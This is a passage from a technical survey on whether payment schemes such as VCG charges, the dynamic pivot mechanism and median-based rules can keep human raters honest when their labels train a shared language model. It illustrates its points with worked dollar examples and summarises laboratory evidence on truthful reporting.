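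A more basic problem is that almost everybody would take the extra dollar every time. The developers would then conclude that the rater's β was very large and that all her values were close to zero. The method works only if people are as erratic in choosing between sums of money as they are in choosing between answers. Landolt and colleagues mention that a common β could be justified if people adjust how long they think, but they admit that this may be difficult in practice.

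A rater's incentives also depend on whether the developers really pay what she picks. With a β of 1, a rater who is honest in Landolt and colleagues' sense turns down the extra dollar 27 per cent of the time. If the payment is real, she can earn an average of 27 cents more per question by always taking the dollar, which makes her labels look far too consistent.

The developers could instead attach the extra pay to the answer A likes less and see how much it takes for her to choose it. Landolt and colleagues note that any pair of options would work in principle, and use identical options to simplify the analysis. If A switches at about $6, the difference between the answers is worth about $6 to her, whatever her β.

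Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five labelers directly how many dollars they would pay to replace one answer with the other, for over 25,000 pairs. This reportedly took 6 to 10 per cent longer than ordinary labelling. A model trained on these amounts predicted other amounts from the same dataset with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on plain choices. This is encouraging, although the test favours the model trained on amounts.

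The labelers didn't pay anything, and Whitfill and Slocum assume quasi-linear utility. They also suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This is harmless for their purpose of learning a single developer's preferences, but in a VCG scheme it would erase differences in how much raters care.

### Scores with a common range

Sun and colleagues lose the same information by giving every group's scores the same maximum. Their proof is valid because they treat these scores as the members' real values, so it doesn't cover a rater whose real stake is larger or smaller than the scores imply.

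Suppose each policy were worth a tenth as much to A, so that she valued X at $1, Y at 40 cents and Z at nothing. Z would then be efficient, with a total value of $11 against $9.40 for Y. But if the developers divide each rater's values by her highest, A's scores are 1, 0.4 and 0, the same as when she cared ten times as much. Y wins by 1.90 to 1.83. If each point costs $6, which is the right rate for B and C, A pays $2 for a policy worth 40 cents to her. She would do better to give all three policies the same score, which would let Z win and cost her nothing.

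### When no set of scores fits a rater's choices

Even with the right units, the Bradley-Terry model may describe a rater badly. Whitfill and Slocum compare an answer with an obvious spelling mistake to one with dangerous medical advice. People would almost always prefer a corrected version of either answer, so the model would assign the two improvements similar values. If a rater picks the correctly spelled answer 99 times in 100, the fitted difference is 4.6. The developers would read this as $4.60, even if she would pay only a cent for the correction.

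The Bradley-Terry model also requires score differences to add up. Suppose a rater prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, each 73 per cent of the time. Her ranking is consistent, but the first two figures imply that she should choose X over Z 88 per cent of the time. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this failure with triangle-curl, which adds up the log-odds of the choices around a triangle of three answers (here 1 + 1 - 1 = 1), squares the result and averages it over triangles. The average is zero only if Bradley-Terry scores exist. A larger neural network can reduce other errors but not this one, because giving each answer a single score forces the differences to add up.

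Such failures can easily occur because the Bradley--Terry model has few parameters. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) points out that n options have n(n - 1)/2 pairs but only n - 1 independent score differences. With ten policies, the model has to fit 45 choice probabilities with nine numbers.

When the model is wrong, the estimates depend on which pairs the developers ask about. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the fit approaches the closest available approximation, giving most weight to the pairs that appear most often. In the example above, the estimated difference between X and Y is 68 cents if the developers ask about all pairs equally often, and 53 cents if they ask about X and Z ten times as often as the other pairs. More labels in the same proportions would not change either figure.

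Missing features cause similar errors. If A likes humour but the developers describe policies only by caution and brevity, they may conclude that she likes short jokes because they are short. They would then overestimate how much she values a short, humourless policy.

### What survives a wrong model

The main step in Landolt and colleagues' truthfulness proof bounds a rater's gain from lying by the error in her own estimated values. This step doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model or linear features. If a wrong model adds an error of up to μ to the statistical error ε, their three one-round guarantees still hold with ε + μ in place of ε.

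Approximate truthfulness therefore still holds if the model is only slightly wrong. But collecting more labels shrinks ε and not μ, so the developers can no longer make the possible gain from lying as small as they like. The biggest loss is in efficiency, because the raters' errors add up. With 100 raters and a μ of 10 cents, the wrong model lets each rater gain at most 10 cents by lying, but it could cost the group $10.

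These guarantees assume that the rater has a definite value for each policy. If she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no set of values fits her preferences, and it isn't clear what an honest report would be.

### Distortion when many people's labels are pooled

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that pooling can produce large errors even if the Bradley-Terry model is right for every individual. They measure these errors by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average value to the average value of the policy the developers end up with.

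Suppose a tenth of the raters value answer 1 at $1 and answer 2 at nothing, while the others value answer 2 at 4.4 cents and answer 1 at nothing. If everyone has a β of 5 per dollar, the pooled labels split almost exactly 50 to 50, but answer 1 is worth 10 cents per rater on average and answer 2 about 4 cents. The logistic curve flattens as the difference in value grows, so the minority's much larger stake adds little to its share of the labels.

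Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers, however many people take part. With values between 0 and 1, the limit is 1.08 for a β of 1, 2.5 for a β of 5 and 5.0 for a β of 10. Ordinary RLHF can do much worse. If raters mostly compare answers that the starting model rarely gives, the fit may be poor for the answers that matter, and the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

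This result supports estimating each rater's values separately. Gölz and colleagues note that many comparisons from the same person would reveal her values up to a constant, which would eliminate the distortion. Developers with only a few labels per rater can't do this. They could instead use Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted alternative would beat in a vote and achieves the lowest possible distortion. But that method doesn't maximise a sum of the raters' values, so the VCG proof doesn't apply to it.

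In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee to overlapping groups of users by giving different groups different policies. In a test with real people's ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This approach could help developers willing to give up the single shared model, but Brodkey and colleagues assume that people choose honestly.

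### The policy raters pay for and the policy they get

Even perfect estimates apply only to the policy that the developers price, and raters may end up with a different one. Developers may train the model further, change its instructions or replace it a few months later. Sun and colleagues charge each group once, when fine-tuning ends, so their charge can't reflect later changes.

Let r(π) be the value a rater actually gets if the developers choose and price policy π, and let v(π) be the value she would get if π stayed unchanged. The gap is g(π) = r(π) - v(π). As before, her honest labels lead to policy H, some other labels lead to S, and v̂ is the estimate from her honest labels.

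The earlier proof works in the same way with r in place of v, so her gain from lying is at most [r(S) - r(H)] - [v̂(S) - v̂(H)]. Replacing r with v + g gives

$$\text{gain} \le \varepsilon + g(S) - g(H)$$

where ε is now the whole error in the estimate of her value difference, including any error from a wrong model. If later changes never alter a policy's value to her by more than γ, she can gain at most ε + 2γ. If they alter every policy's value by the same amount, the gaps cancel and her incentive stays as it was. A final stage that makes the model slightly slower might have this effect. One that makes any model more cautious probably wouldn't, because it would change a bold model more than a careful one.

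For example, suppose Y is worth $4 to A for a year's use, but the developers replace it after three months. She paid $2 for a policy that turned out to be worth $1 to her. If she had expected this and labelled as if all her values were a quarter as large, Z would have won and she would have paid nothing. The developers could avoid the problem by charging by the month. A would then pay 50 cents for three months of Y and come out 50 cents ahead. This works as long as the time a model stays in use doesn't depend on which one wins.

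Another gap arises when users ask different questions from those the raters saw. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* separates the two sets of questions and measures each person's welfare by what the model does in use. The earlier rater puts a weight of $3 on caution and -$1 on brevity, so a policy that scores 0.8 for caution and 0.5 for brevity on the labelled prompts appears worth $1.90 to her. If it scores only 0.5 for caution on users' prompts, with the same brevity, it is worth $1.

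Training can also exploit errors in the reward model. The developers choose the policy with the highest estimated total, which tends to be one they have overestimated. If ten policies are each really worth $10 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $1, the winner will have an average estimate of $11.54. A training run searches through far more than ten policies, so the overestimate can be much larger.

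The safest approach is to put every candidate through all the later stages and test it on realistic prompts before asking raters to compare the results. The developers would then be pricing finished models, so only changes after release could make the deployed model differ from the priced one. But they would have to finish every candidate, even though they would release only one.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

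Landolt and colleagues' proof for repeated rounds adds up the one-round limits, so it needs further conditions. It assumes that a rater's labels don't affect the pairs she sees or her pay during exploration, that her values stay the same throughout, and that everyone else's labels stay the same when she changes hers.

Developers have good reasons to break the first condition. Brodkey and colleagues' active method compares an answer from the current policy with one picked at random. With 100 possible answers, this cuts the number of comparisons in their guarantee by a factor of 50.

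If A's labels affect only her own later pairs, the damage is limited. She may steer the developers towards options she enjoys while they are still learning, but exploration takes up only about T^(2/3) of the T rounds, ignoring constants. Even if she got her favourite option in all of those rounds, her total gain would be of order T^(2/3), provided the new pairs gave equally accurate estimates.

The problem is worse if A's labels affect which pairs B sees, for example because the developers draw pairs from a policy trained on everybody's labels. When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, different pairs lead to different estimates of B's values, as in the shift from 68 to 53 cents. A could then influence her own charge, just as she can when developers pool their estimates. Developers who want to choose pairs adaptively should base each rater's pairs only on her own labels, and use options that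 won't affect her.

### Preferences that change

The second condition fails if preferences drift. Suppose Y's value to A falls steadily from $4 to nothing over 100 stages of labelling. At the end, an estimate based on all her labels will still be about $2. More labels no longer bring the error down to zero, so her possible gain per round doesn't shrink to zero either, and the limit on her total gain grows in proportion to T.

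Using only recent labels reduces this error but leaves more noise. If the developers choose the best compromise, the remaining error is proportional to the cube root of the speed of drift, so preferences would have to change eight times more slowly to halve it. Landolt and colleagues' schedule makes drift harder to detect because the periods without new labels get longer as the scheme goes on. The problems they leave open include costs that change over time and wrong models.

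### Raters who expect another round

A rater who expects further rounds may accept a loss now to gain more later. This can happen even if nobody else changes their labels, because developers often start the next round of training from the current model.

Suppose we apply Sun and colleagues' charge over two rounds to the earlier two-answer example, where rater 1 values answer 1 at $2 and the other two together value answer 2 at $1.50. The KL penalty has a weight of 1, and in the second round it measures the distance from the first round's model. Rater 1 either reports honestly in both rounds or doubles her report in the first.

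| | Honest in both rounds | Doubles her first report |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answer 1 after round 1 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Value minus charge, round 1 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Share of answer 1 after round 2 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Value minus charge, round 2 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Total | 1.77 | 2.26 |

The lie costs her 24 cents in the first round and gains her 74 cents in the second. The single-round proof assumes that nobody can change the penalty, but her first report changes where the second penalty starts.

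Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, extend the VCG charge to such cases. In every round, participants report their current values and what they know about how those values may change. The planner chooses the option with the highest expected total over the present and future, and charges each participant for the loss she causes the others in both:

$$p_i = \sum_{j \ne i}\,[v_j(\pi_{-i}) - v_j(\pi^*)] + \delta\,[W_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\pi^*)]$$

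Here π* is the chosen policy, and π₋ᵢ is the policy the planner would choose now without participant i. W₋ᵢ is the total value the others could expect from the next round onward without her, given the policy in use now, and δ is the discount factor.

The future term can also lower a charge. Suppose three people want to use a machine that can do one task a month, and their tasks are worth $10, $6 and $3. In a single auction, the first person would pay $6. If the machine is available every month and each month's delay reduces a task's value by 10 per cent, she pays 87 cents, because she delays the others' tasks without preventing them.

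In the two-round example, rater 1's lie reduces the best after-penalty total that the others could reach without her in round 2, from 84 cents to 23 cents. Adding this drop to her first charge would turn her 49-cent gain into an 11-cent loss. For honesty to be the best strategy in general, the developers would also have to choose the first model with both rounds in mind.

The dynamic pivot mechanism therefore handles forward-looking raters and preferences that change, even when the policy itself changes them. It also lets people join and leave. It guarantees that people will want to take part rather than leave while the others carry on, which is the right comparison for a shared model. But honesty is a rater's best strategy only if the others will be honest too, a weaker guarantee than VCG gives for a single round.

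The mechanism also assumes that everyone knows how likely each participant's values are to change after each possible decision, which developers don't know. A developer would have to predict how a year with policy Y would alter A's tastes, and then plan all future models with and without her. The survey *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2017) keeps the assumptions of private values, quasi-linear utility and independent information for the basic mechanism. Independence could fail if the same news story changed many raters' opinions at once. The mechanism also doesn't correct a wrong scale or preference model, because it starts from reported values, not comparisons.

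An easier remedy for the two-round problem is to start every round from the same original model. Rater 1's first report then can't affect the second penalty, and her best plan is to be honest in both rounds, as long as the other raters don't react to what she does. The developers would lose what the model learned in earlier rounds. They could retrain it on the old labels, but then her first report would influence the second model again.

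## Whether money moves raters as the theory assumes

A VCG charge keeps rater A honest only if losing $2 of pay matters to her as much as getting a policy that she values $2 less. Park and colleagues, Landolt and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all build this assumption, called quasi-linear utility, into their models of raters. But some raters act for a cause or an employer, and some can't afford a charge. Even raters who weigh money as the theory assumes may not realise that honest reporting serves them best.

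### Stakes that a charge can't reach

Suppose A believes that a model should never help with animal experiments, and X is the only policy that refuses. If she would give up everything she owns to get X, her honest report is her total savings, say $5,000. X wins, she pays the $11 that B and C could have had from Z, and the result is efficient by the theory's standard. But the $5,000 measures her savings rather than the strength of her conviction, and if B held the opposite conviction and had $8,000, B would win.

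Estimating her values from comparisons doesn't help. She would choose the refusing answer every time, and no finite weight fits such labels best, because a larger weight always makes them slightly more probable. The developers' upper limit on weights would then decide how much her conviction counts.

If A doesn't care about money at all, the charge has no effect on her, and she will report whatever gives X the best chance, as a tactical voter would. That may include claiming that Y, her second choice, is worth nothing.

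A rater who works for a firm may care about money and still find the charge trivial. Suppose a firm would gain $50,000 if the model recommended its products, and it gets one employee onto a panel of 100 raters. The other 99 would each pay $10 to prevent this. The employee honestly reports $50,000, wins, and pays $990. If the panel represents a million users with the same tastes as the other 99 raters, those users lose about $10 million.

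The charge is too low because it covers only the losses of people on the panel. Counting each ordinary rater 10,000 times would raise it to $9.9 million, but the developers would have to know which rater works for the firm, or they would count her report 10,000 times too. If they knew, it would be simpler to leave her off the panel.

### Rich and poor raters

Suppose a poor rater would pay $40, a day's income, for a model that gives clearer medical advice. A rich rater would pay $100, which she earns in an hour, for one that is more fun to talk to. The mechanism picks the fun model because $100 is more than $40. The rich rater pays $40 to the developers, and the poor rater gets nothing.

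This outcome is efficient by VCG's definition, which adds up what people would pay. Economists sometimes defend that definition by saying the winner could compensate the loser and still come out ahead. Here nobody compensates the poor rater, and a refund that depended on her own report would give her a reason to lie.

A rater who is short of money can also have less reason to be honest. If there are only two policies, she still does best to report the most she would pay. With three, she may have no report that is always best. Suppose policy X is worth $10 to her and policy Y $4, but she can't pay more than $5. If the others' reports set the price of X at $6 and Y at $3, reporting the full $10 for X leaves her with a bill she can't pay. If X costs $4.50 and Y costs $1, reporting only $5 for X gets her Y, even though she could afford X and would prefer it.

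The developers could give poor raters' dollars more weight. If they multiplied the poor rater's report by three, the medical model would win by 120 to 100, and she would pay a third of the rich rater's loss, or $33. The VCG proof still holds as long as no rater can influence her own weight. But the developers would need to know everyone's income, and raters would have a reason to understate it.

Developers could also give every rater the same budget of artificial credits to spend on influencing the model. Neither rich raters nor firms could buy more. If the developers settle many questions separately, the poor rater can spend most of her credits on medical advice and the rich one most of hers on tone, so both may get what matters most to them.

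Artificial credits lose much of what made VCG attractive:

- **Comparisons between people:** A rater who cares little about anything has as much influence as one who cares a great deal.
- **A simple best strategy:** Leftover credits are worthless, so a charge hurts only if the rater could have used the credits on another question. To spend them well, she has to guess what influence will cost on each question.
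- **Single decisions:** If there is only one question, everyone spends the whole budget on it, and the result is an ordinary vote.

Raters could also sell their credits to each other for cash, which would bring back the advantage of the rich.

### When pay has a floor

Charges come out of a rater's wages, and a law or contract may set a minimum she must keep. If she earns $50 for an hour's work and must keep at least $15, the developers can charge her at most $35. Once her charges reach that limit, she can exaggerate further without paying more.

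Suppose she values one answer s dollars more than the other, and a lie big enough to reach the limit raises the probability of that answer by Δp. If F is the highest possible charge and c is what she would pay for an honest report, lying doesn't benefit her as long as

$$s\,\Delta p \le F - c$$

The largest stake that the charge can offset is therefore (F - c)/Δp.

In the earlier pool of 1,000 raters, with the others evenly divided, an honest rater pays very little and gets her preferred answer about half the time. If she claims a stake of many thousands of dollars, she can raise that to nearly 100 per cent. This makes Δp about a half, so the charge can offset a stake of about twice F, or $71 when F is $35.

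To deter a rater with a $1,000 stake, F would have to be about $380. The developers don't know who has such a stake, so they would have to pay all 1,000 raters $395 for the hour instead of $50. That would cost an extra $345,000, and they would recover little of it through charges.

They could instead cap the reports. If nobody could report a stake above $500, no charge would exceed about $31, so the floor would never apply. But a rater with a $1,000 stake would then get only half the weight she should.

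Users who label without pay have no wages to lose, so F is zero unless the developers can charge them in some other way. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid payments because they consider them "often impractical in real-world applications".

### What people did in experiments

Economists were testing VCG charges in laboratories long before anyone proposed them for language models. In a typical test, a group decides whether to carry out a shared project. The experimenters tell each subject how much money she will gain or lose if the project goes ahead, so they know whether she reports truthfully. Economists call this version of VCG the pivotal mechanism because a subject pays only if her report changes the decision.

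Early results showed little truthful reporting. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) explained the rules to groups of five or ten people in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*. *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) states that fewer than 10 per cent of their reports were truthful. *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005) notes that 13 of the 20 subjects never reported their true value. Attiyeh and colleagues had expected more truthful reports and did not settle on an explanation.

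Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suggest one reason subjects don't report truthfully. In any particular situation, some other report does just as well as the truth, so subjects have trouble seeing why the truth is special. Rater A would have the same trouble. If B and C are honest, she gets Y for $2 whether she says it is worth $3, $4 or $9 to her, so she could take part many times without learning that $4, its true value to her, is the only safe answer. When Mori and Kawagoe gave subjects a table of the payoffs from each possible report, as well as the rules, the share of truthful reports rose from 16 to 47 per cent.

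Many truthful mechanisms also have bad equilibria, in which nobody can gain by changing only her own report but the group reaches a decision the designer didn't want (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2007). In the earlier example, B and C are in such an equilibrium when both report $20 for Z.

In *Secure Implementation Experiments*, Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom (2003) tested whether this matters in practice by comparing the pivotal mechanism with a VCG rule that has only one equilibrium. That rule sets the level of a shared good, and each person has a single ideal level to report, so any misreport leaves her worse off. They published the final version in 2006 with Takehiko Yamato.

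Healy also let groups choose a level, but each group had five people who played repeatedly without knowing each other's preferences. Homma and colleagues went back to yes-or-no projects, with pairs of subjects who saw only payoff tables and were never told the rules.

| Experiment | Decision and group size | What subjects saw | Truthful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attiyeh and colleagues | Yes or no, 5 or 10 people | Rules | Under 10% |
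| Mori and Kawagoe | Yes or no | Rules | 16% |
| Mori and Kawagoe | Yes or no | Rules and payoff table | 47% |
| Saijo and colleagues | Yes or no, 2 people | Payoff table | Both people in 50% of pairs |
| Saijo and colleagues | Level of a good, 2 people | Payoff table | Both people in 81% of pairs |
| Healy | Level of a good, 5 people | Repeated play | 50% |
| Homma and colleagues | Yes or no, 2 people | Payoff table | 74% and 82% for the two roles; both people in 61% of pairs |

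The figures for Homma and colleagues include reports one unit below the true value, which always paid the same as the truth.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement in later tests comes from payoff tables, because those tests also used smaller groups. The published version of the last experiment, *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* (2022), includes pairs who heard the rules but saw no table. Among these pairs, 12 of the 20 people in one role and 15 of the 20 in the other settled on truthful or equivalent reports. With tables, the numbers were 11 and 14. So tables made almost no difference for pairs, though they may matter in larger groups.

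Untruthful reports often did little damage. In Homma and colleagues' test, at least 93 per cent of pairs correctly approved the project. In Healy's test, most untruthful reports earned subjects the same as the truth would have, given the others' reports. VCG was also the most efficient of the five mechanisms he compared. His subjects seemed to respond to the others' average choice over the last few rounds instead of working out the best strategy in advance.

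Some subjects may have had motives besides money. In the pairs who heard the rules, three of the 20 people with the higher value tended to understate it. Understating it cancelled the project, which lowered her own payoff from 21 to 20 but raised her partner's from 19 to 20. *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* shows that this makes sense for someone who strongly dislikes being better off than her partner. A rater with similar feelings might understate her values so that the others get the model they want.

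A policy trained with a KL penalty shifts slightly with every report, so it is more like the level of a good than a yes-or-no project. This is encouraging because every lie then lowers the rater's payoff. But in a large pool, a small lie lowers it too little for her to notice. A table of every policy and every combination of other people's reports would also be far too large to show her.

These experiments tested whether people understand the payments. They couldn't test whether money can offset a moral or political conviction, because the experimenters created the subjects' stakes by promising them money.

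### People who dislike lying

Many people stay honest even when lying pays. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) cites a review of 90 papers in which about 40,000 subjects gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying about things like the roll of a die.

Brown and colleagues ran their own experiment with 159 people. Its rules made truthfulness a dominant strategy, as VCG does, but it didn't use VCG payments. Pairs of workers reported whether they were beginners or experts. A beginner who claimed to be an expert lost nothing, and if both workers made that claim, they did better at the expense of a third person.

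When the choices had the neutral labels "Option A" and "Option B", beginners chose the truthful one 20 per cent of the time. When they had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", 65 per cent of their reports were truthful. The researchers also added a third option so that the false claim was no longer a dominant strategy. With neutral labels, this raised truthful choices only to 27 per cent, and the effect on false claims was not statistically significant.

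Developers could easily ask raters to confirm a statement such as "I personally prefer this answer", so that a rater who marked the answer she liked less would be telling a plain lie. But this would do little about exaggeration, because a rater can exaggerate while always choosing the answer she likes better, and so never say anything she thinks is false.

### Rules whose honesty is obvious

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard for rules that ordinary people have to follow. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if, from the moment when honesty and a lie first lead to different actions, the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good as the best possible result of the lie:

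$$\min_{\text{others}} u_i(\text{honest}) \ge \max_{\text{others}} u_i(\text{lie})$$

An auction with a rising price meets this standard. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a bidder and the price has reached $60. If she plans to stay in until $100, the worst that can happen is that she gains nothing, which is certain if she drops out now. She can see this without thinking about the other bidders.

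A sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid gives her the same incentives but fails Li's test. An honest bid of $100 could leave her with nothing, while a bid of $150 could win the painting for $1. She has to realise that if $150 would win for $1, so would $100. Li's idea came partly from experiments in which people bid their true values much more often when they could watch the price rise.

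VCG payments for a shared model fail in the same way. Suppose A values X at $10 and Z at nothing. If she reports honestly, Z may win. If she claims that X is worth $14, B and C may want X too, and she gets it for free. Honesty would also have got her X for free in that case, but to see this she has to think through what the others might report.

A rising price would solve this if just two raters, A and B, wanted opposite policies. One would eventually drop out, and the other would pay the price reached. But this doesn't work if C is on B's side. If B drops out, C may keep bidding and win, so B could get the policy without paying. If B stays in, A may still outlast them both. Unlike a bidder who leaves an auction, a rater who stops bidding doesn't know what she will get, because she still has to live with whichever model wins. This can happen in more ways when there are more raters and policies.

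The developers could instead show A a price list, with X for $11, Y for $2 and Z for free. She would only have to pick the item she liked best. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that truthful rules without payments can also be described as giving each person her favourite item from a menu that she can't enlarge. But the developers can't calculate A's prices until B and C have reported, so only the last rater can choose this way. They could still show the others their price lists afterwards, so that each could check that an honest report had got her the best item.

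### How often raters steer models

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, published in August 2026, judges that strategic misreporting is not yet a major issue for chatbots, but expects it to grow as algorithms make more important decisions and the people affected openly debate how they should behave. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe labelers who might misreport to reinforce a narrative they favour. Both papers reason from people's incentives and don't measure how often people misreport.

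The judgement about chatbots is plausible, since paid raters often don't know whose model they are training and each has little influence on it. Even Arena's operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate their leaderboard.

But a lack of known cases is weak evidence, because labels don't reveal a rater's motives. If she always prefers answers that favour one political party, she may be trying to influence the model, or she may think those answers are better.

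A developer could learn more by randomly assigning raters either to train a public model or only to test the labelling software, and telling them which. If the raters training the model favoured their own side more strongly, some of them would probably be misreporting their preferences.

The problem is more likely to appear where each decision matters a great deal to someone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* tests its methods on people's preferences about who should receive donated kidneys and food. A patient waiting for a kidney would have reason to skew her labels towards patients like herself. A VCG charge would also work badly, because it would give richer patients more influence over who gets a kidney.

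## Limiting rater influence without payments

Developers who can't charge raters, or think charging them is unfair, need another way to limit their influence. Without charges, a rater can claim to care as much as she likes about the outcome, and Sun and colleagues found that raters can then nearly always gain by misreporting. A rule that keeps raters truthful without payments therefore has to ignore most of what they report about how much they care, so it will sometimes pick a policy with a much lower total value than the best one available.

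### How one rater can spoil the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues show how much damage one rater can do to Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that estimates each rater's values from her labels and picks the policy with the highest cautious estimate of total welfare. Their example uses a feature that nobody cares about.

Suppose eleven raters compare policies P and Q, and the developers assume that no policy is worth more than $100 to anyone. P writes clearly, and ten raters value it at $9.90 each. The eleventh doesn't care about clarity but likes humour, and Q has just enough of it to be worth one cent to her. Q also puts nearly everything in tables, which none of the raters care about. If everyone is honest, P wins by $99 to one cent.

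The eleventh rater can't make Q win by exaggerating her love of humour, because Q contains so little of it and the developers limit the weight on any feature. But if she labels as though she loved tables, her estimated value for Q rises to $100, and Q wins. She gains a cent and the others lose $99, which she would have had to pay under VCG.

The example works only if the ten honest raters' combined value for P is no more than the maximum one rater can claim for Q. If each of the ten valued P at $50, a single rater couldn't outvote them. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the model for the worst-off rater or group, can reward a rater for claiming to dislike a feature she doesn't care about.

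### Why exact truthfulness costs so much

An exactly truthful method without payments avoids such lies, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters it can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total. Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard published in 1973 and Satterthwaite separately in 1975. The theorem applies to elections in which voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win. It shows that a voting rule that uses no randomness and never rewards a false ballot must be a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

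The proof turns a training method into an election:

1. Give each policy a feature of its own, so that raters can value the policies in any order.
2. Turn each voter's ranking into values. Her first choice is worth $1, her second choice slightly less, and the rest almost nothing.
3. Run the training method on these values and declare the policy it picks the winner. If the method is truthful, so is this voting rule.
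4. When all the raters have the same ranking, the method must pick their first or second choice, or it would lose nearly everything. Since they could agree on any ranking, at least three policies can win.
5. By the theorem, one rater is then a dictator.

Suppose there are ten raters and the dictator values X at $1 and Y at 99 cents, while the other nine value Y at $1 and X at nothing. The method picks X, which is worth $1 in total, although Y is worth $9.99.

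Adding randomness doesn't improve the worst case. A later theorem by Gibbard shows that a truthful randomised rule is a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider raters who all have different favourites but share a second choice. A dictator would pick her own favourite, and if there are enough policies, a rule limited to two of them will rarely include the shared second choice.

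The theorem assumes that raters could rank outcomes in any order. It does not apply to VCG because a VCG outcome consists of a policy and a charge, and every rater prefers a lower charge for the same policy. In the example, the rater who prefers X would have to pay $9 to get it, but it is worth only one cent more to her than Y.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests replacing ordinary averaging with rules that are harder to manipulate, such as Condorcet-consistent rules. These pick the policy that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, if one exists. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also applies to these rules, so they may make profitable lies rarer but can't eliminate them.

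### Averages and medians

Truthful rules can do better if the developers know something about what raters might want. Suppose each rater reports only how much more or less a fully cautious model is worth to her than one with no caution. The three honest reports are -$2, -$1 and $6.

Their average is $1, so developers who average the reports choose the cautious model, which is worth $3 more to the three raters together. But if the first rater reports -$6 instead of -$2, the average falls below zero, the developers choose the model with no caution, and she is $2 better off.

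The median report is -$1. The third rater can't change it by claiming $600 instead of $6, and the first has no reason to exaggerate because she already gets what she wants. However, even if everyone is honest, the median leads to the model with no caution and the raters lose the $3, because a large stake counts no more than a small one, as in a majority vote.

### The pessimistic median algorithm

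Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to several features at once. Like Landolt and colleagues, they assume that a rater's values are a weighted sum of known features and that her labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has five steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's labels.
2. Draw a region around each set that very probably contains the rater's true weights.
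3. Take one point from every rater's region and find the median weight on each feature. Do this for all possible combinations of points to get a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its lowest value under any of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The algorithm relies on the strong assumption that developers can set each feature of a policy anywhere in its range, whatever they choose for the others. The algorithm can then hold a separate vote on each feature, so a rater can't gain on one by lying about another.

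Suppose instead that the developers can only choose between a brief policy, with 0.5 for caution and 0.5 for brevity, and a long one, with 0.75 for caution and 0 for brevity. The raters' weights in dollars are as follows.

| | Caution | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Median, all honest | 1 | 1 |
| Median, if rater 1 claims not to care about brevity | 1 | 0 |

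With honest reports, the median values are $1 for the brief policy and 75 cents for the long one, so the brief policy wins. If rater 1 claims not to care about brevity, the brief policy's value falls to 50 cents and the long policy wins. She values the long policy at $2.25 and the brief one at $2, so she gains 25 cents by lying. Real models probably have many such links between features, since a more cautious answer is often longer or less helpful.

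If the assumption holds and the developers know everyone's weights exactly, honesty is a dominant strategy. With weights estimated from n labels per rater, a rater's gain from lying is, with probability at least 1 - δ, at most

$$c\,C_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features, k is the number of raters and c is a constant. C_i is large if there is any policy about which rater i's comparisons reveal little. As with Landolt and colleagues' bound, four times as many labels roughly halve the limit, and the constant grows very quickly with the strength of the raters' preferences.

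Raters still have a small incentive to lie, because the estimate of a rater's preference can have the wrong sign. A rater who slightly likes caution might appear to dislike it, and exaggerating makes this less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such exaggeration does no harm, because it only helps the developers see which way she leans. Their limit on lost value stays the same despite it.

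That limit, on the average value per rater, is

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(k/\delta)}{k}} + c\,k\,C^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

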